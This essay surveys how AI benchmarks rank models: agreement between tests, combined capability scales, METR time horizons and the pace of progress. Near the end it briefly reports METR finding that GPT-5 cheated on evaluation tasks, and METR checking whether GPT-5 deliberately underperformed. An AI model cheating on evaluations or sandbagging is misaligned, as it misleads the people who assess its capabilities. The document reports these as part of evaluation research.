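The computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes an even harder check in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that benchmark rankings hold elsewhere more reliably than benchmark scores do.

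### Why language models are harder to rank

Programs in the ImageNet contests generally learned from the same training images. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and some include much more material that resembles the tests than others do. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They consider training on leaked test items malpractice, but not this. Still, it can make one family of models look better than another just because it trained on more of this material.

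Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

The average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks ranked about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. Benchmarks for the same skill did not agree much more, with an average τ of 0.55 for the two mathematics tests. Zhang and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. The average τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs of models, and τ increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

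This is strong evidence that unequal practice causes much of the disagreement between tests. However, the new rankings show how good each model could become with extra training. The original scores are more useful to someone who plans to use a model as it is, because a model that has practised mathematics may really be better at it. The largest models in the study had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Many companies don't let outsiders train their models, and many benchmarks have no training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that needs no separate training data, and reports a similar improvement in agreement between two mathematics tests.

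Hardt also points out that a ranking that combines several tests can be unstable. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests and B beats A on a third. If a leaderboard ranks models by their average place, A leads with 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two more models are added that come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third, A's average place becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67. B then takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of places would prevent this, but the tests with the widest spread of scores would then have the most influence.

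### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most models have taken only some of the available tests, and old tests are too easy for new models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind dealt with both problems by estimating a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark on the same scale. The expected score is

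score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* determines how steeply the score rises around that point. It works much like Chatbot Arena's formula, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model.

Ho and colleagues anchored the scale to WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, by giving it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The table below shows what the formula predicts for three OpenAI models on WinoGrande and on an imaginary harder test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

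| Model | Capability | Expected score on WinoGrande | Expected score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| o1 (high reasoning setting) | 2.28 | 91% | 29% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 10 points apart on the easy test and 62 points apart on the hard one, although the difference in capability is the same. With a combined scale, researchers can therefore compare models from different years without treating a point on one test as equal to a point on another.

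The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. To test the formula, they repeatedly held back a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions accounted for about 86% of the variation in the held-back scores, with a typical error of about ten percentage points (mean squared error 0.0098).

That is good enough to distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-5, but not to choose between leading models. The top ten models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, a difference of at most five points on a test with a slope of 1. The check was also fairly easy, because the researchers usually had other scores for the same model and for the same benchmark. It doesn't show that the scale can predict how a model will do on a new kind of work.

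Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to popular tests. They estimated each model's capability from benchmarks that major developers had reported, then again from benchmarks they hadn't. The first estimate was higher by only 0.12 units on average, or less than three months of progress, and the difference could have been due to chance. This is some evidence that tuning had not badly distorted the overall scale, though a few scores could still be inflated.

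### How much does one factor explain?

Researchers can also study this by looking for a single number per model that explains as much of the variation in the models' scores as possible. In Zhang and colleagues' data, one such number explained 70% of the variation, and 86% after all the models had received the same training. In a set of cybersecurity tests, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found one that explained 95%.

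But a common factor can explain nearly all the variation in scores while the rankings still differ. If some models score 20% and others 90%, the gap between the two groups accounts for most of the variation, even if the order within each group is nearly random. Two of those cybersecurity benchmarks test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities, yet their rankings of the same ten models had a τ of only 0.29. For benchmarks on identifying attackers, the τ was 0.24. The study links the conflicting rankings to differences in scoring, such as how a program extracts the answer and whether it accepts alternative names for an attacker.

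Rewording a benchmark's questions can also change how models rank. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tested this on models that convert text into embeddings. On English data, the old and new rankings had an average rank correlation (τ) of 0.56. Rankings from repeated rewordings agreed with each other more closely than that, so random variation was not the main cause of the change. Image classifiers kept their order much better when Recht and colleagues replaced every photograph.

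There is less evidence about Chatbot Arena and Humanity's Last Exam. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models in longer conversations in European languages and compared the results with other rankings. For the five models compared, its ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena's on eight of the ten possible pairs (τ = 0.60) and with the Humanity's Last Exam ranking on six (τ = 0.20). With so few models, a difference of two pairs is too small to show that a conversation test agrees better with the Arena, although that would make sense.

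### When two tests disagree about the leading models

OpenAI's results from September 2026 show how much the choice of test matters when comparing GPT-6 Astra with its rival Claude Fable 5.1:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
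| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 |

Under Ho and colleagues' formula, the model with the higher capability should do better on every test, so the formula can't produce this pattern. Chance is a poor explanation for the exam result, because a gap of 7.8 points on 2,500 questions is several times the margin of error. Astra may be better at mathematics and Fable 5.1 at finding or recalling specialised facts. Errors in the exam's answer key and differences in the tools or in the websites that testers blocked could also have contributed.

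OpenAI reports scores for Astra and Fable 5.1 on 15 capability tests, and Astra is ahead on 14. But Fable 5.1 is ahead on the independent index, which combines a different set of tests. Counting wins in a developer's own table is therefore a poor way to rank models, because the developer chose which tests to include.

Some of these differences follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found that a second factor improved the predictions. He named it "Claudiness", meaning that a model is good at programming but weak at vision and mathematics. Fable 5.1's lower score on FrontierMath fits this description, although the analysis covered much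 older models.

Better statistics can also help predict performance elsewhere. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated each agent's underlying ability instead of just averaging its scores. On every benchmark in the comparison, ranking agents by estimated ability matched their results in outside sources more closely than ranking them by average score.

A large gap between two models' scores on a fixed test is good evidence about which will do better on similar tasks. Someone choosing between models with similar scores would learn more by trying both on a sample of the actual work.

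### Measuring models in hours of human work

Most people can't tell from a score of 60% what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to solve this by measuring tasks by how long they take people. Kwa, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise as they completed a collection of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model succeeds at half of. If a model nearly always succeeds at ten-minute tasks, succeeds at half of the two-hour ones and fails nearly all the day-long ones, its 50% time horizon is two hours.

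Ho and colleagues used time horizons to check their scale. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Individual benchmarks explained less, with a median of 62% across the 18 that had enough data. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average, which is surprising because METR's tasks are also mostly about software.

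Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

A model with a 27-hour time horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and a business may need it to succeed nearly every time, so the horizon doesn't show that the model can replace an employee for 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a new employee. An experienced member of the team might finish much sooner. METR also expects time horizons to vary enormously between different kinds of work. A graph based on software tasks can't establish that AI will soon replace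 many office workers, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the graph often suggest this.

### Why capability is getting harder to measure

METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. Most of the tasks in its original collection took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer ones in January but acknowledged that the newest models could already do most of the collection. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, METR has to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time from very few failures, or by extrapolating beyond its longest tasks.

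The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The January update shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, but the estimate for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed.

Longer tasks are expensive because METR has to pay people to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

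Work that requires judgment is also harder to score. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a research idea is worth pursuing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks of this kind from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on such tasks too, but the models are clearly worse at them than their success at programming would suggest.

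### Does a high score mean faster work?

Even in programming, work that passes a test may not be good enough to use. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, for reasons including poor code quality and failure to follow the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject some code written by people, so the fairest comparison would have them judge human and AI code without knowing which is which.

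In a 2025 randomised trial, METR measured how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI. With AI tools from early 2025, they took 19% longer, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

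The time-horizon results and the trial's results can both be right because they compare AI with different people. A model may save a newcomer hours of reading but slow down someone who already knows what to change and then has to check the model's work. In the later, smaller study of reproducing papers, people working with unfamiliar code and a newer model were about twice as fast with an agent.

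The 2025 result is now too old to show whether current models slow developers down. According to an update linked from METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and others held back tasks they especially wanted to use it for. The remaining tasks were probably the ones where AI helped least, so METR could not get a reliable estimate and decided to redesign the study.

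### Tracking the pace of progress

A fixed test can show that newer models do better than older ones, but it is less clear whether any test can show how fast AI is improving. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmark scores only rank models, because nobody knows whether a one-point gain always represents the same improvement. A rise from 50% to 51% might be trivial on one test but reflect an important new ability on another.

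On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, which looks like steady progress on a graph. Their formula for converting capability into time horizons turns the same gain into a 7.6-fold increase each year, which looks explosive. Neither graph is wrong, but they could give a reader very different impressions of how fast models are improving.

A change in the rate of progress on the same scale is more informative. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed starting around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by a similar amount in 2024. However, when Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. Because the two measures agree, a false alarm is less likely, though both rely heavily on tasks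 whose answers a program can check.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI progress accelerated on three measures, most of them focused on programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check, because developers can't train models on it as easily.

More recently, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range leaves little doubt that progress sped up, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its main conclusions, according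 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Ruling a capability in or out

Fixed tests are best at showing that a system can do something. If an agent gets a paper's code working and reports the right results on new tasks without shortcuts, it has that ability, at least with the tools it used. Even a low score can show an important ability. Lewis gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative. A 5% success rate at breaking into secure computers would matter for the same reason, though an agent that got only 5% of invoices right would be useless.

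Testers still have to check how the system succeeded. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

Ruling out a capability is much harder, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. For example, GPT-5.4's score on CORE-Bench v1.1 was almost twice as high with a better scaffold. A model might also do worse on purpose. METR looked for signs of this in GPT-5's reasoning and considered it unlikely. METR also asked OpenAI a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

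A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability if several teams have tried hard to raise the score and the capability clearly requires being able to do the task. For example, a model that can't find any weakness in a simple program, even with good tools and plenty of time, probably can't break into a well-defended one. But the best models now pass most of the simple tests that could have ruled out more dangerous abilities, and harder tests are expensive to build.

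Even a sound negative result may soon be out of date. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person 108 hours, four times the longest time horizon METR reported in November 2026. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 108 hours in just over seven months, possibly before the next test is built.
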